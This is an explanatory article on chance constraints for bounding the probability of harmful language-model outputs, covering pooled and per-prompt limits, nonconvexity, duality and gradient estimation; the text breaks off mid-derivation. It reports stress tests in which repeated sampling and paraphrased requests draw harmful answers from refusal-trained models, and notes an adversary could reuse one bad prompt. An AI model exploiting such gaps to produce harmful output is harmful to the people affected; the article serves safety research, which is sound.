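# Chance constraints on harmful outputs and why they are hard to optimize

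## What does it mean to bound the chance of a harmful output?

A chance constraint requires that an unwanted event happen with no more than a stated probability. Planners in industry have used such constraints since the 1950s for rules that cannot hold in every case but should hold in nearly all. For a language model, the unwanted event is a harmful output, such as a response that helps someone commit fraud or an AI agent's deletion of a company's records. The developer chooses a limit, perhaps one harmful output in a thousand, and looks for the most useful model that stays within it.

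A language model can refuse a request on one try and give detailed help with the same request on the next, so it makes sense to limit the probability of a harmful output. The responses vary because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the response is complete.

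It is more useful to measure how often a model answers a request harmfully than to check a single response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model received 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick to get around the safety training. When the software always chose the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of these responses may have been flagged in error, since an automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 will flag at least one for most requests. But the same judge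 flagged nothing for more than 80% of the requests to Olmo, so judging errors alone probably do not explain Llama's 74%.

### What goes into the probability

Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that fixes how to act in each situation. The policy π gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y|x). That probability depends on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompts arrive from some distribution D, such as the traffic of a chat service or a list of test questions. A harm score c(x,y) rates how harmful response y is as an answer to prompt x, and a response counts as harmful when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Whatever assigns the score is the judge: a classifier, another language model or a person. (For an agent, y can stand for a whole sequence of actions.) The violation probability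 is then

P[c(x,y) > τ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(·|x),

and the chance constraint requires it to be at most α.

Someone has to choose each of these ingredients, and the measured chance of harm depends on those choices. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would have given harm rates at least as high. The prompt distribution matters as much. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that reads both images and text, with a 5% limit on its harm rate over a set of harmful training prompts. The trained model gave harmful responses to 6.5% of the adversarial prompts held back for testing. A separate judge scored those responses, so both the prompts and the judge differed from those used for the 5% limit.

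### An average in place of a rule

Most constrained training of language models has limited the average harm score rather than the chance of a harmful output. The standard reference is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, collects people's comparisons between pairs of responses, fits a reward model that predicts their preferences, and trains the policy to earn a high reward. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each response safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm. *Safe RLHF* trained a reward model R(x,y) on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm data. The cost model outputs a harm score that is positive for harmful responses, negative for harmless ones, and higher the worse the response.

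The zero threshold comes from the safe-or-unsafe labels. When Dai and colleagues fitted a cost model to the rankings alone, it identified the more harmful of two responses 69.5% of the time but matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, and no cut-off on its scores separated the safe responses from the unsafe. A ranking orders responses but doesn't fix the point where harm begins. This matters more for a chance constraint than for an average, because a chance constraint uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on.

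What Dai and colleagues wanted at the outset was stricter than either kind of limit. They wrote down the requirement c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they replaced it with an expected-cost constraint:

maximize E[R(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] + d ≤ 0,

where E denotes the average over prompts and responses. The number d is a setting that they introduced to exert control over the probability of harmful responses. It was 0 in the first of their three rounds of training and 3 in the other two, so that the average score had to reach −3 or lower. Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, grows while the average sits above its limit and shrinks once the average has dropped below. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme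 ones sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

The training made the model less harmful. Human reviewers flagged 53.08% of the starting model's responses on the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The second and third rounds also added prompts that the researchers had written to attack the latest version of the model, so the drop is not due to the constraint alone. The researchers measured the 2.45% rate after training, and could not have set it in advance by choosing d. Suppose that no response can score below −10. An average of −3 then guarantees only that at most 70% of responses are harmful, because a policy that scores −10 on a little over 30% of its responses and barely above zero on the rest still meets the limit. If scores have no minimum, the limit on the average does not bound the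 share of harmful responses at all.

### A rule that holds almost all the time

The alternative came from the oil business. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied how to schedule heating-oil production when demand depends on the weather. Charnes and Cooper (1959) then gave the approach its general form and name in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. A later review by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, describes its origin. The client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, was the major supplier of a product of national importance and had a policy of meeting all demand. Its resources were not enough to do so in every conceivable winter, and it had already fallen short several times.

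The planners first modelled the problem as a game against nature, in which the plan must survive the worst weather the model allows. They found this unsatisfactory because weather doesn't act like an opponent who knows the plan and wants to harm the company. So they gave the weather a probability distribution and restated the company's policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time".

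Dai and colleagues stood at much the same point, with a rule meant for every case and no way to enforce it in every case, and they relaxed it by taking an average. Charnes and Cooper relaxed theirs by naming the share of cases in which it may fail. For a language model, with the threshold at zero, that gives

P[c(x,y) > 0] ≤ α

in place of E[c(x,y)] + d ≤ 0. One thing does change in the move from oil to text. In the heating-oil problem all the chance lay outside the planner's control, whereas a language model adds randomness of its own through the draw of each token. The old framework has room for this: the 1972 review notes that a randomized decision rule fits once the planner treats the rule's own random draw as one more uncertain quantity.

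### Two policies under both limits

Take two policies and a threshold of zero. Policy A scores +10 on 1% of its responses and −1 on the rest. Policy B scores +0.5 on 30% of its responses and −1 on the rest. Their average scores are

A: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.89
B: 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.55

Both averages are negative, so both policies pass a limit of zero on the average. Under a chance constraint with α = 5%, policy A passes with a violation probability of 1% and policy B fails with 30%. B still passes the limit on the average because each harmless response contributes −1, which offsets two mildly harmful ones.

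Tightening the average limit to −0.6 would exclude B and still allow A, but choosing that limit requires already knowing the two policies. If B's harmless responses were more clearly harmless, scoring −5 instead of −1, its average would fall to −3.35. That would satisfy even the limit from the later rounds of Safe RLHF, although B's users would still get a harmful response 30% of the time.

Policy A shows the opposite weakness, which is that a chance constraint ignores how bad the violations are. If A's worst responses scored +1,000 instead of +10, its average would jump to 9.01 and fail the limit of zero, but its violation probability would stay at 1% and pass. A crude insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent each count as one violation. Mohandas (2026) acknowledges in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* that such constraints limit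 how often violations happen, not how severe they are. Limiting frequency is enough if everything above the harm threshold is about equally unacceptable. If the scores above it range from an insult to a massacre, a developer could add a second limit with a higher threshold and a much smaller α. For example, a 0.01% limit on scores above 5 would rule out policy A.

Terms from finance make it easier to see that a chance constraint does not account for the severity of violations. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out that a chance constraint on a single score is equivalent to a limit on its value-at-risk, the level that the score stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 5%, that level is −1 for policy A and +0.5 for policy B. The scores in the remaining 5% of the distribution can be arbitrarily high without changing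 the value-at-risk. Conditional value-at-risk, the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes, increases as those scores increase.

The average is an especially weak safeguard when scores can be negative, because good responses can then cancel bad ones. Scores that never fall below zero help only somewhat. With such scores, an average of μ caps the probability of exceeding τ at μ/τ, by Markov's inequality, but Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that any violation probability below that cap remains possible. Their proof uses a case much like policy A, in which the harm is somewhat above τ with probability α and zero otherwise. They study fine-tuning, and their score measures how much less likely a known safe response has become since training began. In their main experiments the threshold is 0.1, so an average of 0.05 would allow almost half of the safety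 examples to exceed it. Guaranteeing their 5% target through the average alone would require lowering the average to 0.005, which would also rule out many models that meet the target comfortably.

### When the label is yes or no

The two limits are equivalent if the judge only labels responses as harmful or harmless. Let the harm score be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and let p be the probability of harm. The average score is then 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p. Policy A therefore has an average score of 0.01 and policy B an average of 0.30, and limiting the average to 0.05 is equivalent to the 5% chance constraint. Angell and colleagues use this equality when they write the harm probability of a request as the average of a 0-or-1 label.

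A method labeled "expected cost" can still enforce a chance constraint, as Han's does. Its scorer returns the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and training keeps the average of these probabilities under a budget ε. If the scorer is accurate on average, this average equals the harm rate, so the budget is a chance constraint over the training prompts.

The condition about accuracy is important. Han shows that when the scorer overestimates the rate by b, and training settles with the constraint exactly met, the true rate is ε − b. In an experiment with a parallel budget for needless refusals, the scorer estimated the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 0.18 when the labelled rate was 0.02. With a budget of 0.10, this bias of 0.16 left a target of −0.06 for the true rate, which no model can reach, so the penalty weight on refusals kept climbing even though the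 model hardly ever refused without cause. A constant error like this does serious damage when a score is used as a probability, though it does little when the score is only used for ranking.

A yes-or-no label can also cover several kinds of harm. Dai and colleagues label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, so a limit on the unsafe rate is what Geng and Xie call a joint chance constraint. The alternative is to set an individual limit for each category. If the 14 individual limits add up to no more than α, the joint constraint also holds, because the probability of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Dividing a joint limit of 5% equally gives about 0.36% per category, which is stricter than necessary when the same responses tend to be harmful in several ways.

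So the choice between an average and a probability matters for graded scores. With yes-or-no labels, we still have to choose which randomness the probability covers.

### Over all prompts, or for each one?

Whether an output is harmful depends on two random draws, the prompt and the model's response. Let p(x) be the probability that the response to a fixed prompt x is harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines this quantity for responses up to a given length and observes that two models may refuse a prompt in the same way while their values of p(x) differ substantially. A limit on harm can use p(x) in at least three ways. A pooled constraint limits the average of p(x) over all prompts, which is the violation probability defined earlier. A per-prompt constraint limits p(x) separately for every prompt. A nested constraint allows some prompts to break the per-prompt limit but caps their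 share at ρ.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 different prompts, all equally likely, and consider three policies:

- The concentrated policy always responds harmfully to one of the prompts and never to the other 999.
- The spread policy responds harmfully to each of the 1,000 prompts with probability 0.1%.
- The patchy policy responds harmfully to 100 of the prompts with probability 5% and never to the other 900.

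With α = 1% and ρ = 0.5%, the verdicts are as follows.

| Constraint | Requirement | Concentrated | Spread | Patchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | average of p(x) ≤ α | passes (0.1%) | passes (0.1%) | passes (0.5%) |
| Per-prompt | p(x) ≤ α for every x | fails (one prompt at 100%) | passes (all at 0.1%) | fails (100 prompts at 5%) |
| Nested | share of prompts with p(x) > α is at most ρ | passes (share 0.1%) | passes (share 0) | fails (share 10%) |

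A pooled limit treats the concentrated policy and the spread one the same because both have a pooled rate of 0.1%, even though the concentrated policy gives a harmful response every time someone sends it the one bad prompt. A per-prompt limit of α always implies a pooled limit of α, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. The nested limit implies a weaker pooled limit. If a share ρ of prompts is unrestricted and the rest stay under α, the pooled rate can reach almost α + ρ, which is 1.5% here.

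The distinction between pooled and per-prompt limits is nearly as old as chance constraints. Charnes and colleagues studied two-stage plans, in which the planner learns some of the uncertain quantities before making the second decision. They separated constraints on the total probability of a violation from constraints on its conditional probability, given what the planner has already learned. The model has already seen the prompt when it starts to respond, so the pooled limit corresponds to the total probability and the per-prompt limit to the conditional one.

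Mohandas applies the per-prompt version to hallucinations (fluent but false statements) rather than harm, and lets the limit differ from prompt to prompt. Mohandas criticizes several earlier statistical methods for controlling risk only on average over inputs. Some questions are so ambiguous, or leave out so much context, that a given model cannot meet the limit on them, and Mohandas's proposed system then returns no answer. Refusing is often the right response to a harmful request, but it may leave a patient who asks an ambiguous medical question without help.

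The versions also protect different people. A pooled limit protects those affected by the total number of harmful outputs, whether the public that suffers the frauds or the operator who has to answer for the incidents. For them, the concentrated and the spread policy are equivalent, since each produces about 1,000 harmful responses in a million. But this protection holds only while prompts arrive in the assumed proportions, and someone who wants harmful output does not choose prompts at random. If they find the concentrated policy's one bad prompt, they can send it every time, and every response they get will be harmful.

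The per-prompt limit guards against that person and protects the honest user whose question happens to be rare. It is very demanding, because "every prompt" includes every rewording. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times and estimated p(x) for all the versions. One request asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated the probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. A limit checked on only one phrasing may therefore protect only the people who use that phrasing.

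A nested limit protects the senders of most prompts but gives the rest no assurance, since the probability of harm on an exempt prompt can be as high as 100%. The value of ρ also doesn't determine which prompts are exempt. They might be unrelated, unusual prompts, or they might all be questions in one language that the safety training barely covered, in which case a small ρ would hide a complete failure for one group of people. The advantage of a nested limit is that evidence can support it. No test covers every prompt, but tests on a random sample of prompts can estimate the share whose risk is too high. Angell and colleagues use that share to forecast how likely it is that at least one prompt in a new batch will exceed a given level of risk.

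## Why are probability constraints nonconvex, and does a randomized model escape the problem?

Once a developer has set a limit, they must find the most useful policy that meets it. The difficulty of that search depends heavily on the shape of the set of allowed options. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line between opposite sides crosses the hole.

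If the allowed set is convex and the objective is concave, a search that makes only small changes cannot get stuck at an inferior option. Concave means that the objective's value at any point between two options is at least the matching weighted average of their values. Every point on the straight line from an inferior option to the best one is then allowed, and the objective rises from the first small step along that line. Neural networks learn through many small changes to their parameters, so convexity would be very useful here, but chance constraints usually make the allowed set nonconvex.

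### One failure in three

Suppose a planner must choose a number x before learning which of three equally likely scenarios will occur. The low scenario requires x to lie in [0,1], the wide scenario in [0,4] and the high scenario in [3,4]. No number satisfies all three, so the planner accepts failure in one scenario.

| Choice of x | Low | Wide | High | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to 1 | holds | holds | fails | 1/3 |
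| between 1 and 3 | fails | holds | fails | 2/3 |
| from 3 to 4 | fails | holds | holds | 1/3 |

The allowed set is [0,1] together with [3,4]. Both 0.5 and 3.5 are allowed, but their midpoint, 2, fails twice as often as the limit permits. If the planner wants x to be as close as possible to 2.5, a search that starts at 0.5 and moves in small steps stops at 1, because the next step would break the limit, even though the best choice is 3.

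Each scenario allows an interval, which is convex. If the planner had to satisfy every scenario, the allowed set would be the overlap of the intervals, and an overlap of convex sets is always convex. If the planner may fail one scenario, the allowed set is instead a union, with one piece for each scenario it could give up. Giving up the high scenario leaves [0,1], giving up the low one leaves [3,4], and giving up the wide one leaves nothing. Geng and Xie describe the same structure in problems with many variables, where the number of convex pieces can be astronomical or even infinite.

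*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) proves that when each scenario's requirement is convex, an average of allowed points in n dimensions fails with probability at most n + 1 times the tolerance. With one variable and a tolerance of one third, the bound is two thirds, which is exactly the failure rate at x = 2. The bound is too loose to be much help in large problems. At a tolerance of 0.1%, it reaches 100% with 999 variables, and language models have billions of parameters.

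### Choosing which scenarios to give up

With 100 equally likely scenarios and a 5% limit, the planner may let the constraint fail in any five, and there are 75,287,520 ways to choose them. With 1,000 scenarios and the same limit, there are roughly 10^85 ways to choose the 50.

A problem with many possible choices isn't necessarily hard, since a clever method might avoid checking them all. In *An integer programming approach for linear programs with probabilistic constraints*, Luedtke, Ahmed and Nemhauser (2008) give each scenario a yes-or-no variable for whether the plan may abandon it, and require the total probability of the abandoned scenarios to stay within the limit. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every case quickly would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithms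 exist.

Their proof uses a simple version of the problem, in which all scenarios are equally likely, each one only sets a minimum for each variable, and the cost is the sum of the variables. Suppose each person in a network has a variable, and each pair of people who know each other is a scenario that requires both of their variables to be at least 1. Six such pairs involve at least four people, and they involve exactly four only if those four all know each other. The cheapest plan that satisfies six scenarios therefore costs 4 if the network contains such a group, and more if it doesn't. The same construction works for groups of any size, and finding large groups of this kind is a well-known NP-hard problem.

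Finding a nearly optimal plan is hard too. Geng and Xie cite a result by Ahmed that, under the same widely held belief, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within any fixed multiple of the optimum. These results concern the worst case, however. Luedtke and colleagues went on to strengthen the yes-or-no formulation and solved considerably larger problems to optimality than earlier researchers had.

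### The convex exceptions, and why a neural network meets neither

Some chance constraints do have a convex allowed set. The mathematician András Prékopa found the best-known family in the 1970s, using log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. Such a density has a single hump and tails that fall at least exponentially fast. Examples include the bell curve and a uniform spread over an interval. According to *Pattern Method for Probabilistic Programming Problems* (Lejeune, 2010), the allowed set is convex when the functions that must stay above zero are concave in the decision and the uncertain quantities together, and the uncertain quantities have a continuous log-concave density.

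For example, suppose x must land within 0.5 of a random target, and the planner accepts failure half the time. If the target is at 0.5 or 3.5 with equal probability, the allowed set is again [0,1] together with [3,4]. If the target instead follows a narrow bell curve centred on 2, the chance of success is highest at x = 2 and falls off on either side, so the allowed set is a single interval.

The other exception is a single linear constraint with Gaussian noise, meaning noise that follows a bell curve. A weighted sum of such noise is also Gaussian, so the probability depends only on its mean and standard deviation. At a 5% limit the constraint becomes

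mean(x) + 1.645 × standard deviation(x) ≤ limit.

The mean is linear in x and the standard deviation is convex, so the allowed set is convex. This holds for any tolerance up to one half. Above that, the multiplier, which was 1.645 here, becomes negative and the argument fails. Geng and Xie suspect that this may be the only chance constraint that is easy to solve. In the log-concave case the set is also convex, but calculating the probability can require an integral over many uncertain quantities.

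A language model meets neither set of conditions. Its harm score is not a linear function of its parameters, because the model multiplies parameters from successive layers together and applies nonlinear functions between them. Its uncertain quantities are prompts and tokens, which come from discrete lists and have no density, and Lejeune notes that the convexity results do not carry over to discrete uncertainty. Treating the random numbers used to draw tokens as the uncertain quantities would supply a density, since they are spread uniformly over an interval, but the harm score would still not be concave. A tiny change in a parameter can swap one token for another and make the score jump, and a concave function cannot jump in the interior of its domain.

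### What a coin toss changes

Everything so far assumes that the planner commits to one number. Suppose the planner instead tosses a fair coin between 0.5 and 3.5. Each number fails in one third of cases, so the overall failure rate is

½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅓,

which is within the limit. Averaging the numbers gave 2, which fails two thirds of the time. Averaging the probabilities of choosing them only averages their failure rates. If the planner chooses a probability distribution over numbers, the allowed set is therefore convex. *Semidefinite Programming For Chance Constrained Optimization Over Semialgebraic Sets* (2014) uses this restatement to attack chance-constrained problems in general. The cost is size, as the search for one number becomes a search over infinitely many possible distributions.

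A language model already is such a distribution. With 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, its pooled harm probability is

H(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y|x) · 1[c(x,y) > τ].

The policy π enters this sum only as a multiplier, so H is linear in π. If a service sends a share w of its traffic, chosen at random, to policy π₁ and the rest to policy π₂, its harm probability is

w · H(π₁) + (1 − w) · H(π₂).

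When both policies stay at or below α, so does their mixture. This also holds for each prompt, so the set of policies that satisfy a per-prompt limit is convex too. The threshold τ does not affect convexity, because the policy does not change which responses exceed it.

This holds for mixtures of whole responses but can fail when models are mixed token by token. Suppose a user asks about combining bleach with another cleaner. One model always answers "It is dangerous" and another always answers "It isn't safe". If software averages their next-token probabilities at every step, it writes "is" or "isn't" with equal probability. After "It is", the first model continues with "dangerous", but the second may well continue with "safe", the word it always ends with. The combination then produces "It is safe" a quarter of the time, although neither model would ever give that answer on its own.

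A single token-by-token policy can still reproduce the safe mixture, but at each step it has to weight each model by how likely that model is to have written the text so far. Only the first model could have written "It is", so its continuation gets all the weight and the answer ends in "dangerous". Every mixture of response distributions is therefore a possible policy, provided the policy can depend on everything written so far.

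### What duality adds

The training method in *Safe RLHF* replaced its constraint with an adjustable penalty λ. Duality theory studies when such a penalty can do the job of the constraint. Suppose a developer has a cautious model with a usefulness of 60 and no harmful outputs, and a bold model with a usefulness of 80 and a harm probability of 2%. The limit is 1%. The penalized objective is

usefulness + λ × (0.01 − harm probability),

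which gives 60 + 0.01λ for the cautious model and 80 − 0.01λ for the bold one. For every λ ≥ 0, the larger of these values is at least as high as the usefulness of any policy within the limit, because such a policy gets a bonus or nothing from the second term. The lowest of these upper bounds is 70, at λ = 1,000. If the developer has to pick one model, the best allowed usefulness is 60, and the difference of 10 is the duality gap. If the developer can send each request to one of the models at random, an even split achieves a usefulness of 70 with exactly 1% harm, and the gap is zero.

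*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) proves that the most a planner can reduce expected cost by randomizing equals the duality gap of the problem without randomization. In its toy example, a coin toss between two paths has an expected cost of 15 and a 1% chance of failure, which beats the lowest-cost single path that meets the 1% limit. One of the two paths must therefore exceed the limit by itself. A pooled limit on a language model allows the same thing, so half of a service's users could be talking to a model that is twice as harmful as the limit permits.

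Reinforcement learning complicates this because its policies are rules for single steps, and expected rewards are not concave in those rules. The bleach example shows how averaging the rules step by step goes wrong. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is still zero. The proof describes a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The set of achievable frequencies is convex, and the objective and constraints are linear in them.

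The theorem requires bounded rewards, a search over all possible policies, and constraints that limit expected values. Some policy must also satisfy the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition). For a limit on harm, a model that refuses everything would usually meet this condition. A limit on the probability of visiting a forbidden situation counts as a limit on an expected value if the harm score is 1 or 0. The paper's experiment uses a limit of this kind. An agent on a grid has to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and must avoid the unsafe bridge, which is on the shortest route, with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the detour.

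*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) studies a stricter requirement, that a whole trajectory stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It bounds the gap by roughly δ times the penalty weight from a related problem with a limit on the average, so the gap is small, though not proven to be zero, when δ is small and safety requires giving up little reward. The agent in the paper reacts only to its current state. The situation is better for a language model that can read its full history, because the mixing argument for responses then applies to whole trajectories.

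### Matching the best value without finding the policy

A zero gap means that some penalty weight gives the right optimal value, but training with that weight may not produce the right policy. In the example with the cautious and the bold model, the bold model is better under the penalized objective for any λ below 1,000, and its harm probability is 2%. For any λ above 1,000, the cautious model is better, with a usefulness of 60. At exactly 1,000, the two models and all their mixtures tie, so the penalized objective does not favor the even split.

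*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure with a robot that patrols three rooms. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms, and as much of the rest as possible in the third. Choosing evenly at random between the permitted moves solves the task. But no set of penalty weights singles out that policy, and the standard training method keeps switching between policies that each violate a requirement. After 400,000 rounds, the requirements held on average over time, but the policy at any given moment could still be bad. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the penalty weights while the robot works. A chat service run this way could alternate between periods of needless refusal and excess harm. Language-model developers normally deploy the model that training ends with instead, as *Provable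 Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out.

Language-model training usually breaks such ties by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the objective. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response distribution has moved from that of a reference model. This penalty is strictly convex, so each λ has exactly one best policy. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) both use this fact to show that the constrained problem has a unique solution. The latter also proposes checking Slater's condition by testing a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated safety score.

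*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the argument to the expected-cost constraint from *Safe RLHF* and reduces the search over all policies to a search for a single number, λ. For a given λ, the best policy is the reference model π_ref with its probabilities reweighted:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp[(R(x,y) − λ·c(x,y)) / β],

where ∝ means "proportional to". With yes-or-no harm labels, scored 1 and 0, the formula solves the pooled chance constraint. It also shows how the best policy distributes the risk. The penalty multiplies the odds of a harmful response by the same factor, e^(−λ/β), on every prompt. If that factor is 1/100, a prompt with a 50% chance of harm drops to about 1%, and a prompt with a 1% chance drops to about 0.01%. The prompts that were riskiest before the penalty are still the riskiest after it.

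*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* proposes optimistic primal-dual training, which reduces the oscillations between policy and penalty. The paper proves that the final policy approaches an optimal one, assuming the policy can be any distribution over responses.

### The parameters bring nonconvexity back

Developers can't set response probabilities one by one. They adjust the parameters θ, and averaging parameters is very different from averaging the responses that they produce. Take a toy network with two parameters, u and w. It reads a number x, which is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and refuses with probability

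1 / (1 + e^(−5uwx)).

With u = w = 1, the network refuses 99.3% of harmful requests. With u = w = −1 it behaves identically, because the minus signs cancel. If every harmful request it does not refuse leads to a harmful response, both settings have a harm rate of 0.7% on harmful requests and pass a 1% limit. At their midpoint, u = w = 0, the network refuses half of all requests, so its harm rate is 50%. Choosing between the two original settings by coin toss for each request would keep the rate at 0.7%.

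Because the label in this example is yes or no, a limit on the average harm score would also exclude the midpoint. Expected-cost constraints, like chance constraints, are generally nonconvex in θ. Nonconvexity is therefore a weak reason to prefer a limit on the average for neural networks, although it was a good one for planners with linear models. A stronger reason is that rare harmful outputs provide little training signal.

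The duality results survive in part. Paternain and colleagues show that restricting the search to what a network can represent costs at most an amount proportional to

ε / (1 − γ),

where ε measures how far the network may be from reproducing an arbitrary policy, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the representation error counts a hundredfold. The bound also grows with the penalty weights, so a limit that is hard to satisfy loosens it. In the bridge experiment, the gap widened as the researchers made the agent's representation coarser, and with a very coarse one the agent failed to learn a workable route. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) finds a similar relation for language models that translate questions into database queries under several constraints. Its theorem gives a zero gap if the network can represent every policy, even though the problem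 is nonconvex in the parameters.

No one has measured ε for a large language model across all possible prompts, so these bounds do not yield a usable number. They also depend on finding the best parameters for each λ to compute the dual value, and that search is nonconvex as well. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm always comes within a fixed margin of the global optimum. In their grid experiment, the gap practically vanished when they computed the best route exactly. When they took a single learning step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, and in theory it is guaranteed only to end up near zero.

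*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation. It gives guarantees for a constrained version of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It leaves the extension to parameters for future work because the problem can then be nonconvex.

A developer could avoid averaging parameters by keeping several trained versions and choosing one at random for each request. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider doing this with the policies that training passes through. They call storing the whole sequence of parameters impractical, and say that finding a single set of parameters that reproduces the mixture is itself difficult. A mixture of two models is more realistic, but it requires hosting both. Penalty training can still work in practice, as the results of Dai and colleagues show, but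 a disappointing result doesn't prove that no better policy exists within the limit.

### A limit on the share of risky prompts

Nested constraints are nonconvex even for someone who could set every response probability directly. Suppose a service receives two equally likely prompts, and at most half of the prompts may have a harm probability above 10%, so ρ is one half and α is 10%. One policy has harm probabilities (0, 1) on the two prompts, and another has (1, 0). Each policy exceeds 10% on only one prompt, so both pass. Mixing them evenly gives (0.5, 0.5), which exceeds 10% on both prompts and fails.

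The pooled harm probability is 50% in all three cases, but mixing spreads the harm over more prompts. The allowed policies are those for which at least one of the two harm probabilities is 10% or less. They form an L on a graph with one probability on each axis.

If the service tosses a coin for every request, users face the failing mixture. If it tosses the coin once, before launch, and keeps the chosen policy, the deployed policy passes either way. A developer who wants to use randomization under a nested limit would have to state whether a prompt's harm probability includes that initial toss.

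With 100 equally likely prompts and ρ = 5%, the developer can exempt any five prompts, which again gives 75,287,520 possible choices. For unrestricted policies, the choice is easy. The response distribution for one prompt can change without affecting any other, so the developer can calculate how much usefulness each prompt would gain from an exemption and exempt the five with the largest gains. In a real network, the same parameters serve every prompt. Lifting the limit on one prompt changes the behavior on others, and the gain from each exemption depends on which other prompts are exempt, so simple sorting no longer works. Even where sorting works, the best policy leaves the model unprotected on the prompts where the reward model most strongly prefers a harmful response, because exempting those prompts gains the most usefulness.

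## Why is it hard to get a training signal from rare harmful outputs?

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ in small steps that follow a gradient, the slope of some quantity with respect to each parameter. To push the harm probability below a limit, developers need the slope of that probability. Ordinary training finds slopes by tracing an error back through the network, but tracing the judge's yes-or-no label back through a randomly drawn response to θ gives a slope of zero.

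### The label and the response both jump

The harm indicator h(x,y) is 1 if the harm score c(x,y) exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0, raising a score from −3 to −2.9 leaves h at 0, and raising it from 2 to 2.1 leaves h at 1. The slope of h with respect to the score is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where h jumps and the slope is undefined.

A smoother label would solve only half of the problem, because the response jumps as well. The Gumbel-max construction makes this visible by separating the model from the random draw. For every possible next token v, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −log(−log u), and then picks the token with the largest value of

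log π(v | text so far) + g.

Each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model gives it. The noise doesn't depend on θ, so once the noise is fixed, the prompt and θ determine the response.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and either helps with a fraud, with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), or refuses. It helps whenever θ is larger than the noise for refusing minus the noise for helping. If that difference is 2, the model switches from refusing to helping as θ passes 2. With a million fixed draws of the noise, about half of the responses help at θ = 0. Raising θ to 0.001 turns about 250 refusals into help and leaves the rest unchanged, so the harm probability rises by 0.00025 even though almost every response has a slope of zero. A method that averages the slopes of individual responses misses this increase because it comes entirely from the few responses that jumped.

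### A gradient that needs no slope from the judge

The way out is to differentiate the probabilities of the responses instead of the responses. In the formula for the pooled harm probability, H = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y|x) · h(x,y), only π depends on θ. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

∇H = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y|x) · h(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[h(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

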